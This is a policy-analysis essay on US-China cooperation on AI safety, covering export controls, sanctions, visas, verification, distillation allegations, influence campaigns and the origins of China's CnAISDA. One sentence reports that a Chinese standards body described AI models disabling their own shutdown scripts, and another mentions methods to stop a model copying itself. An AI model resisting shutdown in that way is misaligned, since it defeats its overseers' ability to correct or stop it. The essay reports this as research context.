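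The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. Exporting models with at least two trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, could require a licence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size, as PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) points out. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and ensure that AI "remains under human control".

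The draft export controls would not affect most existing safety research. They don't cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A foreign scientist could therefore keep testing published Chinese models and citing Chinese papers. New open-source releases and joint research abroad could qualify for automatic licences.

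Testing a model before its release, as the London IDAIS statement proposed, would be harder for a foreign evaluator. The largest Chinese models are the most likely to need a licence. Giving a foreign laboratory an unreleased model, or unpublished details of a safeguard, could count as exporting restricted technology. The exception for joint research might cover the exchange, depending on the final wording. Until the wording is settled, Chinese evaluators such as Concordia have an advantage, because developers can show them models without exporting anything.

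### Sanctions on foreign institutes

China can also cut off a foreign organisation completely. In March 2021 it sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, which 80,000 Hours describes as Europe's leading think tank on China. The sanctions were part of China's response to European sanctions on Chinese officials, and they barred the people and institutions named from travelling to China or doing business there. MERICS was a prominent target in a dispute between governments and had not broken any rule on research visits, so other research institutes can't protect themselves from similar sanctions by following the law.

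In August 2026, Beijing used a similar measure against six American organisations that it accused of supporting US sanctions over Xinjiang. The six include the advocacy group Human Rights in China, according to Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026). Nobody in China may transact or cooperate with them. Under the new border rules, immigration officers can also refuse entry to foreigners on such lists, according to the law firm CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

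None of the six has AI safety as its main focus. But many organisations that run dialogues with China also publish criticism of it or advise Western governments on sanctions and chips. If Beijing listed one of them, its Chinese partners would have to end all contact, even if they found the work useful.

### The Entity List

The United States restricts what outsiders can give to two important Chinese organisations. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, saying its research helped modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. It added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March. American exporters need a licence to send either organisation goods, software or technology that fall under US export rules, and the government usually refuses to grant one.

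Zhipu's listing does not forbid conversation with the company, and the export rules do not cover published research. An American researcher can download Zhipu's open-weight models, test them and publish the results for Zhipu's engineers to read. The rules would cover sending Zhipu an unpublished American testing tool and might cover private technical advice on repairing a safeguard, so it is legally easier to publish a flaw in a Zhipu model than to help fix it privately.

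Institutions often go further than the law requires. After the United States listed Huawei in 2019, the engineering association IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then reversed the decision within days when it learned that the rules allowed this. American companies also held back from technical standards meetings that Huawei attended, until the Commerce Department issued a rule in 2020 to bring them back. A university lawyer who has never dealt with AI safety may well decide that a workshop with Zhipu isn't worth the trouble.

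Government research cooperation has narrowed too. When the United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which the US government defines to include AI. Scientists can still write papers together, but joint work on the safety of advanced models no longer has the agreement's official backing.

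In October 2026 the US government ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry called this an abuse of national security and urged Washington to make good use of the new AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order covers what agencies use, so a university or a private evaluator can still study a Chinese model.

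### Visas and security clearances

Chinese researchers who want to study AI safety in the West may have trouble getting in. Since 2020 the United States has barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it links to China's military. Since September 2020 Britain has required postgraduate students from China and some other countries to undergo security vetting if they want to study AI, as 80,000 Hours explains. The vetting depends on the subject, so it may apply even to students who want to work on safety topics such as interpretability.

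Westerners who spend time in China may find it harder to get some government jobs later. Helen Toner, then director of strategy at CSET, has suggested that long stays in China or close and continuing contact with Chinese citizens can make it harder to get an American security clearance. Some people have told 80,000 Hours that even a visit might rule out certain Western government jobs. These are reports from individuals, and the effect probably depends on the job and the kind of contact. But the American government also pays students to learn about China through its Boren Awards, hoping they will later work for it.

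Working at a company on the US Entity List carries more risk. 80,000 Hours warns that a job at Zhipu, Huawei or SenseTime could count against someone who later seeks a US security clearance or a job on a sensitive American project. An engineer who had improved safety at a Chinese lab would know how it makes decisions, but might be unable to advise the American officials who most need that knowledge.

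China has comparable rules. More than six months of study abroad can disqualify a Chinese applicant from some public jobs, such as police posts. But in October 2025, China introduced a visa to attract foreign scientists and engineers. Both governments want expertise from the other country but distrust the people who have it, which helps explain why the field is so small.

### The example of Energy Foundation China

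Energy Foundation China shows how much a foreign funder can do within these limits. This nonprofit, registered in California, has supported Chinese research on energy and climate policy since 1999. The Packard Foundation helped start it, and most of its money has come from American and European foundations. It has given away tens of millions of dollars a year, far more than the disclosed grants for AI dialogues.

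The foundation gave grants to Chinese research institutes, many of them attached to ministries, and paid for foreign specialists to explain how other countries had designed their rules. The institutes then made recommendations to officials in their own name. The foundation itself did not campaign in public or tell the Chinese government what to do. When the NGO law came into force, it registered its Beijing office with the NDRC, the economic planning ministry, as its supervising body. The NDRC was responsible for much of the policy the foundation wanted to improve, and it now coordinates AI policy as well.

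Two cases of influence are relatively well documented. The foundation supported the Chinese automotive research centre that worked on the country's first fuel economy standards for passenger cars, issued in 2004. It also paid for a trial in Shandong province, in which two steel companies agreed in 2003 to energy-saving targets with help from American government scientists. In 2006 China began a national programme that set targets for about 1,000 of its largest industrial energy users. The programme used a method similar to the Shandong trial's, and some of the same experts advised on it.

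China had strong reasons of its own to act. Its oil imports were rising fast, and its leaders had set a national target for reducing the energy used per unit of economic output. The foundation probably influenced the design of these policies more than the decision to have them. Design still matters, since a badly designed standard would have saved less fuel.

AI safety funders would find this hard to copy. Energy efficiency saved Chinese companies money and reduced a dependence that worried the leadership, whereas a safety test can delay a product that the NDRC wants people to adopt. Energy researchers could also measure their results in tonnes of coal saved. The closest equivalent would be to fund practical work that a government agency already wants, such as methods for testing AI agents, through an institute that advises the agency. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are obvious candidates,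 but both are close to the state, and working with them could attract criticism in Washington.

Energy Foundation China has already attracted such criticism. At a Senate hearing in June 2025, the Republican senator Ted Cruz accused it of funding American climate groups to weaken the US energy industry for China's benefit. Critics pointed out that most of its staff are in Beijing and that its chief executive, Zou Ji, used to work for a Chinese government climate centre. The foundation has funded American organisations, including the Natural Resources Defense Council and RMI, a clean energy institute. But both also work in China, so the grants alone don't show that the foundation paid for campaigns in the United States. Its main donors are Western foundations, not the Chinese government.

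The critics had a stronger case about the foundation's closeness to the Chinese state, which the NGO law makes unavoidable. A foreign funder with an office in China has to submit its plans to an official supervising body every year. If an AI safety foundation opened an office there, American politicians who already suspect AI safety advocates of serving foreign interests could cite this arrangement as evidence.

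## Does engagement help Beijing more than it helps safety?

So far, talks on AI safety have brought Beijing neither American chips nor an American slowdown. Hawks, who want a harder line on China, make stronger points about verification and research. Nobody could reliably check a serious agreement today, and some safety research would also help China build more dangerous systems. These are good reasons to keep certain subjects out of the talks but weaker reasons to end the talks, because a dangerous Chinese model could do damage in the United States whether or not the two countries were speaking.

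### Trading chips for safety

The most common hawkish objection is that Beijing discusses safety to get something else. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, makes this argument in full in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the May 2026 summit. He argues that the Chinese government fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears terrorists with a dangerous model, so it treats safety talks as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is the Geneva meeting of 2024, where Chinese diplomats complained about controls on AI chips. The Diplomat (2024) reported the same complaint that month.

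McGuire would still have Washington talk to Beijing, but only about safety and while applying "maximum pressure". He estimated that China was eight months behind in AI and would produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year. He thinks the American lead could grow to 18 or 24 months if Washington stopped Chinese companies from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and buying chipmaking equipment. In his view, China would then want limits on American AI, and would keep its own promises for fear of being caught breaking them.

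Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, draws the opposite conclusion. After a visit to China, he argued that the chip controls had failed, according to The Wire China (2026). The news site Domino Theory reports that he wants Washington to consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and points out that China built powerful AI despite them.

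Few of the specialists who favour talks support Mallaby's trade. Singer rejects it, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls off the agenda. An obvious weakness of the trade is that China could keep using the chips after it broke the promise.

Washington has since loosened some controls, but not for the sake of safety. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia and other companies to sell some high-end chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls this a "pay-to-play scheme". The two governments had no AI dialogue at the time. Beijing didn't welcome all the chips, either. Julian Gewirtz, another former member of Biden's security council, told ChinaTalk that Chinese regulators were forbidding companies to buy from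 Nvidia because they feared giving Washington leverage. So Beijing isn't simply using safety talks to get whatever technology it can, though it may still want better chips than those on offer, or the equipment to make its own.

The two former officials also give different accounts of how the talks began. McGuire writes that the Chinese government "has long sought such a dialogue", whereas Gewirtz recalls the Americans pressing a reluctant Beijing. If Gewirtz is right, the talks did not begin as a Chinese plan to get chips, although Chinese diplomats tried to use them for that in Geneva.

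Beijing kept talking to Washington about AI in November 2026 even though Washington was tightening chip controls. A scandal at Nvidia had revived support in Congress for tighter controls, and the Commerce Department said it was finalising rules to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke thought the scandal had ended any hope of cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, predicted that the dialogue would survive, and the two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen the following week.

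Some hawks also fear that China will use safety to slow American companies down. According to SCSP, Trump said in September 2026 that efforts to constrain AI were a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. But that same month Beijing dismissed a proposal by the head of Anthropic to slow frontier development, which a government hoping to slow its rival through safety talks might have welcomed. A hawk could answer that the plan would have bound China too, and that Beijing would rather see Americans slow down alone. Covert Chinese campaigns against American data centres fit that explanation better, but they have little to do with safety talks.

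### Promises nobody can check

McGuire, who once worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, says that any AI agreement with China would be "impossible to verify" and that China, whose record on arms control he considers poor, would probably break it. He cites prominent Chinese military thinkers who regard arms control as a "struggle" in which the strongest countries try to keep their lead. He adds that the United States and the Soviet Union reached no substantive nuclear agreement until 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that Chinese leaders have never had a comparable scare.

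McGuire is largely right about whether a binding limit on AI development could be verified today. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reviews the available methods. An inspector might want to confirm that a training run used no more than an agreed amount of computing power, or that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data. Researchers have proposed building such checks into chips, but the work is at an early stage and the chips would have to resist tampering. Researchers can prove mathematically that some software meets its specification, but the methods are far too undeveloped for language models.

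Verification can also create risks. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre may learn how its owner protects it. A country that helps design a check could hide a flaw in it and use the flaw to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the checks in public and paying people who find flaws. They cite the Open Skies Treaty as an example of how to limit what inspectors learn. Under the treaty, countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. The planes may carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed country may inspect them before take-off.

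Much of what people want to do with China, however, doesn't need verification. MacCarthy and Schonander propose exchanging good technical practices without negotiating a deal. If Chinese evaluators learned a better way to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, Washington would not have to trust them to use it, because using it would make China safer. McGuire himself accepts that both countries want to keep biological weapons away from terrorists and that this will eventually require cooperation. He also calls the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons "sensible and important", although neither government can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance.

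The shared interest may be weaker than Americans assume. Matt Sheehan suggested to ChinaTalk that the United States sees itself as a target of foreign terrorists, whereas China worries more about domestic ones and about the United States. He called this a "half-baked take", and Gewirtz disagreed, saying that the Party under Xi Jinping is unusually preoccupied with worst cases. Proposing that both countries screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences would be a sensible way to find out who is right. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* sees a small but real chance that the two governments could agree to this. Each could do the screening at home, without revealing anything about its AI models.

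### What safety research gives away

A technique that makes AI safer can also make it more powerful, so sharing it with a rival can help the rival in both ways. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model both better behaved and more useful.

Tests have a similar problem. To find out the worst a model can do, an evaluator has to draw out its full ability, and the same techniques work just as well for someone who wants a stronger model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now receive this instruction automatically. A military laboratory could also use a good test of hacking ability to see how close it was to a useful weapon.

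Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any joint project. Could it advance dangerous abilities everywhere? Could it help the rival more than oneself? Could it reveal secrets? Could it give a partner the chance to do harm? They apply these questions to four areas of work:

| Area | What could go wrong | A safer place to start |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims | Inspectors see sensitive equipment, or a partner hides a flaw in the check | Confirming how much computing power a training run used |
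| Shared protocols | Governments bend the rules to favour their own companies | A common definition of an AI incident |
| Shared infrastructure | A partner uses the computers or software to build stronger models, or tampers with them | General software for running tests |
| Tests of models | Evaluators reveal how to draw out dangerous abilities, or what they know about weapons | Tests for false or biased answers |

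"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and tests, though it doesn't advise against cooperating on the latter two. Several of its 22 authors, including Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, have an interest in finding topics that are safe to cooperate on, but their reasoning is specific enough for a sceptic to check.

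Engagement on safety testing is awkward because the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk, those for hacking and biological weapons, are among the riskiest to share. Singer would discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave before its release. He would not share specialist knowledge of biology or the prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive data. Sheehan also thinks evaluators can exchange fairly high-level information without revealing too much.

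Americans would benefit somewhat if Chinese developers tested their models better. According to Sheehan, their testing for frontier risks is "nowhere near" the level in American laboratories, partly because they spend so much effort complying with other government rules. Singer points out that people can use a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. An American lead of eight months, or even 24, would not stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model and using it to attack an American hospital. A longer lead could still give defenders more time to repair their systems before Chinese models acquired the same abilities.

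McGuire notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other develop nuclear weapons. But they did share some safety technology. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the Americans gave the Soviets the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A method that stops a model from copying itself might meet the same standard, but prompts that get a model to design a virus clearly would not.

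Ending the dialogues would not stop open research from moving between the two countries. Chinese engineers could still read what American researchers publish. American and Chinese researchers also work together more than those of any other two countries, and since 2017 Americans studying AI safety have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country.

Commercial products are probably a much larger source of know-how. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published in September 2026 by three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The agencies say the companies collected billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from American models, "likely with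 Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly used proxy services and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to get around restrictions.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique. They object to its scale, the evasion of access rules and the copying of abilities that American companies restrict. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

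If the allegations are accurate, Chinese companies have learned far more from American chatbots than a safety workshop is likely to teach them. But the dispute makes workshops harder to arrange. DeepSeek and Zhipu are among the companies that safety advocates most want to reach, and an American developer that believes they copied its models has little reason to explain its tests to them.

### Lending respectability to censorship

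Alex Colville of the China Media Project supports dialogue on catastrophic risk, but he worries that foreigners who say China shares their idea of AI safety lend respectability to a system of political control. China's standard for generative AI requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write a set of sample questions, which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public art as a possible form of terrorism.

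The China Media Project then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and described the government's work to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some but also recommended government-sponsored activities. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model said no such process existed. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, so Colville's concern applies to the kind of partner Western organisers invite.

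Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, goes further in *Red Lines* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. He argues that Chinese AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense" and exists to strengthen the Party's authority. He thinks Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined abroad to hide what the term means at home.

This is a fair description of most of China's binding rules, but it leaves out a lot of newer work. Three months after Remler's report, TC260 described models that disable their own shutdown scripts. In November, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which is affiliated with the CAC, published a report that MacCarthy says uses Western-style terms to assess frontier risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also tested models for extreme risks, and Singer notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results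 similar to his own company's.

Foreign scientists can avoid endorsing censorship by naming specific dangers. None of the IDAIS red lines would justify blocking a question about Taiwan. A joint statement supporting "AI safety" in general would give Chinese officials much more room to interpret it as they liked.

Some safety methods can also be used for censorship. The training method that makes a model refuse to explain how to produce a nerve agent could also make it refuse to discuss human rights. Chinese developers already filter training data to control political answers, and the IDAIS scientists asked for the same technique to remove dangerous biological knowledge. China's censors already have effective tools, so foreign research probably adds little. Still, a researcher who doesn't want to help them could work on shutdown tests or DNA screening, which have no obvious use in censorship.

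### Partners who answer to the Party

Remler's most serious point is that Chinese companies have neither the legal right nor the political freedom to refuse a request from the Party. A 2017 law requires all Chinese organisations and citizens to assist national intelligence work. A developer could sincerely promise to keep its models away from the military and then have to hand them over. A Chinese scientist at a dialogue can't publicly oppose the government's position either.

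Outsiders should therefore assume that whatever they tell a Chinese partner, however trustworthy, can reach the state, including its intelligence services. This makes it more important to distinguish safe topics from unsafe ones, but outsiders can still discuss the safe ones.

The Party's control matters less if the purpose is to bring an idea to officials, since an open dissident would have no access to them. Sheehan describes people inside the system who are trying to draw attention to frontier risks. When he asked some of those involved in TC260's 2025 framework what they thought about the risks, they said the subject was on the agenda but they hadn't yet made up their minds. Loyal experts can influence a government that is still undecided, but their loyalty seriously limits them once Xi has taken a position they believe is wrong.

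Talking to people close to the state can also be useful for intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, says talks show Americans where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are. If Washington withdrew, she says, it would lose a way to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This is a good answer to hawks because it doesn't depend on Beijing being sincere, since even Chinese officials who merely repeat their instructions reveal something about what Beijing wants.

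But the Chinese participants learn about the United States too. Chu's argument could put them at risk under China's broad counter-espionage law. A Chinese engineer who reads that Americans value the talks as a chance to find weaknesses has good reason not to attend. Western organisers who use this argument to win support in Washington may lose some of the people they most want to meet.

### The political cost in Washington

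During 2026, American politicians increasingly treated campaigns over AI as a possible channel for Chinese influence. Their allegations are mainly about opposition to data centres and other AI policy campaigns in the United States, and seldom about dialogues between scientists. But the allegations have involved two of the scientists in those dialogues, and they make it riskier for American organisations to have contact with China.

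The most detailed allegations are in Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, which the Bitcoin Policy Institute published in May 2026. The paper describes three sources of support for the campaign against data centres: criticism of the centres in Chinese and Russian state media, nonprofits funded by the Shanghai-based American businessman Neville Roy Singham, and groups that receive money from European billionaires.

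Lyman documents many articles and grants, but he leaves open whether the three coordinate. The billionaires he discusses most are Swiss and British, so their donations are weak evidence of Chinese influence. He acknowledges that Americans have legitimate concerns about data centres' water and electricity use. When he published the report, the authorities had not charged any organisation in Singham's network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register. Lyman used to work for Riot Platforms, an AI infrastructure company, and was a speechwriter for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

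The report's link to scientific exchange is the April event where Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke to an American audience at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. Lyman calls it the "culmination of an influence campaign". He shows that both men have ties to the Chinese state and often appear in its media, where Xue has criticised American chip controls, but he does not show that Beijing arranged the event. The event also could not have inspired Sanders' bill to halt new data centres, because he had introduced it a month earlier.

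OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, provides better evidence of covert activity. OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Users in one group posed as Americans and generated posts against data centres, while users in the other generated comments and cartoons about American technology policy and tariffs. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that the campaigns don't seem to have been effective. The campaigns suggest that someone in China wants to turn Americans against data centres, but they don't explain why so many Americans already oppose the centres. OpenAI also has a stake in the debate because it depends on data centres.

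Politicians soon took up both reports. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate possible Chinese influence on data centre policy (Nomani, 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). He mentioned that Xue works at Tsinghua, a university that American officials often scrutinise for its military connections. On 21 July six members of the U.S. House of Representatives, citing the Bitcoin Policy Institute and OpenAI, asked the department more broadly whether any groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA.

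The House members did not mention dialogues between scientists. But an organisation that invites Chinese scientists to Washington and also takes a position on chip controls could attract the same suspicion, even if all its money is American. Universities and foundations may decide a workshop isn't worth the risk of accusations like those against Energy Foundation China. The official dialogue offers some protection, because it is harder to condemn private experts for discussing a subject that Trump has discussed with Xi. Even Lyman accepts the two countries may one day have to negotiate over safe AI development.

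### The opposite complaint

Critics on the left accuse AI safety funders of making China more hostile. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, blames them for encouraging the chip controls of October 2022. It argues that the controls gave "every indication" of having been guided by CSET, the Georgetown University centre founded with money from Open Philanthropy. Former CSET staff held senior White House posts, and some had already argued for using export rules to hold back Chinese AI. This overlap is good evidence that CSET's ideas reached the government, but it isn't evidence that the funder chose the policy. The Biden administration also had its own military reasons for restricting chips.

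Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still supports work with conflicting aims. It has funded both the Safe AI Forum and *Red Lines*, in which Remler calls advanced Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat" to American security. Although CNAS says its donors have no control over what it publishes, and a foundation may reasonably support people who disagree, a Chinese scientist who looks up the funder will find both grants.

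Anthropic also supports tighter chip controls and argues that they make AI safer. In a May 2026 memo summarised by Domino Theory, the company predicts that if Chinese models catch up, American and Chinese companies will release products faster and spend less time testing them. It also expects governments to be more reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replies that Washington can't publicly describe Chinese AI as the product of theft and authoritarian ambition and then expect Chinese engineers to cooperate on safety.

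Both arguments could be right, since a longer lead might give American companies time to be careful while making Chinese companies less willing to listen. The official dialogue has survived tighter controls so far, but it has barely reached the technical questions where Triolo expects the damage. Chinese officials also have other reasons to doubt that Washington wants them involved. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* notes that the United States did not invite China to a meeting of national AI safety institutes it hosted in San Francisco a few months after the Geneva talks.

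## Did past efforts cause China's positions to change?

Foreign influence probably helped produce the AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 and the launch of CnAISDA two months later. Both imitated what foreign governments and companies had already done, but the Chinese organisers left out the most demanding parts, such as testing models and promising to hold back a dangerous one. The evidence that Western example influenced China is better than the evidence that dialogue or advocacy did. None of these has visibly produced a binding Chinese rule on catastrophic risk.

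### What would count as evidence

No one can observe what China would have done without the dialogues and summits, so any evidence of their effect is indirect. The simplest evidence is timing, because a foreign proposal can't have caused a Chinese policy that came before it. Several IDAIS proposals came after the Chinese policies they might be credited with. But even when a proposal did come first, that is weak evidence of influence, since so much happened in AI policy after the release of ChatGPT that almost any Chinese document came soon after some foreign one.

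Shared wording is better evidence of influence when it is unusual. "Human control" is too common a phrase to trace, but an explicit citation identifies its source. AI Safety in China reports one in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body, where researchers from the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory quoted Geoffrey Hinton and the IDAIS meeting in Venice. They were commenting on TC260's first framework, which had already been published, so the citation shows that people close to Chinese policy read the Venice statement, but not that it shaped the framework.

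Sometimes the same people attend a foreign meeting and later help write a Chinese document. They could have picked up an idea at the meeting and put it in the document, but the organisers may have invited them because they already held that idea.

Insiders' explanations of why they acted may be unreliable, because both sides have reasons to distort them. Foreign participants like to claim credit, and Chinese officials prefer ideas with Chinese origins. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, considers such origins critical to an idea's lasting legitimacy in China. Xue Lan, a government adviser who has signed IDAIS statements, told the podcaster Kaiser Kuo in *Agile Governance* that AI changes too fast for comprehensive rules, so regulators must move quickly and stop treating companies as enemies. That may be the real reason for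 China's approach, or only the one he prefers to give in public.

The Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to control content and promote growth. The most telling evidence of foreign influence would therefore be a change in China's position that served neither aim.

The starting assumption should be that a Chinese rule has mostly Chinese origins. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, looked for the source of each term and requirement in China's main AI regulations and showed how Chinese academics, bureaucrats and journalists had shaped the regulations. The two cases below are among the most likely exceptions.

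### From Bletchley to Paris

In 2023 the British government held a summit on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park and invited China despite fierce opposition. A vice minister of science and technology led the Chinese delegation, which included academics. In November China signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, Britain, the European Union and 25 other countries. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

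At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Britain's planned to test, for example, whether a model could help a novice launch a cyberattack. Some leading Chinese experts saw a chance for formal cooperation and began to want their own institute, according to Singer and colleagues, whose study is the fullest account of CnAISDA's origins.

At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists publicly welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute after remarks by Max Tegmark. In July, the Chinese Communist Party's Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some observers took as a sign that an institute was coming.

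The experts still had to settle who would lead a national institute and what form it would take. Several groups seemed to be competing for the role. New institutes opened in Shanghai and Beijing, and people launched websites claiming to represent a national one. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but no official announcement followed for months.

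At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to build a network of safety institutes, and its ten founding members met in San Francisco that November. China was not a member, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. DigiChina lists three explanations that observers gave in private: Chinese bureaucracy was slow, the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

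CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Eight existing institutions made up the network, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Xue Lan presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

CnAISDA had little of what makes those institutes useful. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Geopolitechs, whose author attended events in Paris, called it a loose network without a secretariat and suggested that the Chinese government either had not decided on its approach or preferred to keep things as they were.

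By October 2025 CnAISDA had hosted a large session at the World AI Conference, and an NDRC official had publicly confirmed that the government backed it. But CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025).

### What the CnAISDA case shows

Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They conclude that the Chinese experts spent years laying the groundwork, and that international statements and the Bletchley summit made AI safety a more legitimate subject in China. They think the government supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global talks. In their view, the case shows that ideas about AI safety can spread to a different political system without a treaty.

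The account is plausible, but readers can't check the interviews. Singer also convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese experts, so he has some interest in finding that international contact matters.

The timing of CnAISDA's creation is consistent with outside influence, and so are the people involved. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, who all helped build it, had signed IDAIS statements. The wording also matches in places. A document presented at the launch lists evaluation, research and standard setting as the work of safety institutes, much as the British institute had described its own functions. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, an idea from the IDAIS statement in Venice five months earlier. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but doesn't mention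 thresholds, so the IDAIS idea is clearer in the version meant for foreign readers.

Domestic motives explain some of CnAISDA's features but not others. Beijing usually prefers to discuss global rules at the United Nations, so joining a set of institutes outside it was unusual. The focus on catastrophic risk is also surprising, because international attention had shifted away from it by then. When France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility of losing control of advanced AI. If China had only wanted to fit in, it could have copied them. The experts' own concerns probably explain why CnAISDA focused on catastrophic risk instead.

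In other respects, CnAISDA is what a government focused on growth would choose. It represents China abroad, costs almost nothing and places no new duties on Chinese developers.

CnAISDA would almost certainly not exist in its present form without the British and American institutes, since it would have had no counterparts. The Bletchley invitation was less clearly necessary. China had declared in 2017 that it would take an active part in governing AI globally, and it published its Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before the summit. Chinese experts would have heard about the new institutes even if Britain had not invited China. Later, exclusion from the institutes' network gave them another reason to build an institute of their own. The dialogues supplied some of the people and phrases, but there is no sign that they persuaded the government to act.

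Singer and colleagues go further and suggest that the people behind CnAISDA may have influenced Xi's call for early warning and emergency response in April 2025. The evidence for this is thin. In late February, two weeks after CnAISDA's launch in Paris, the government released a new national emergency plan that listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Officials must have drafted most of it before CnAISDA existed. Xi's call could have come from ordinary Chinese emergency planning.

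### From Seoul to a Chinese pledge

The second case began at the Seoul summit, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to define thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below these thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, but Zhipu was the only one of them to sign. The Chinese government also did not join the ministers' statement on developing shared risk thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024).

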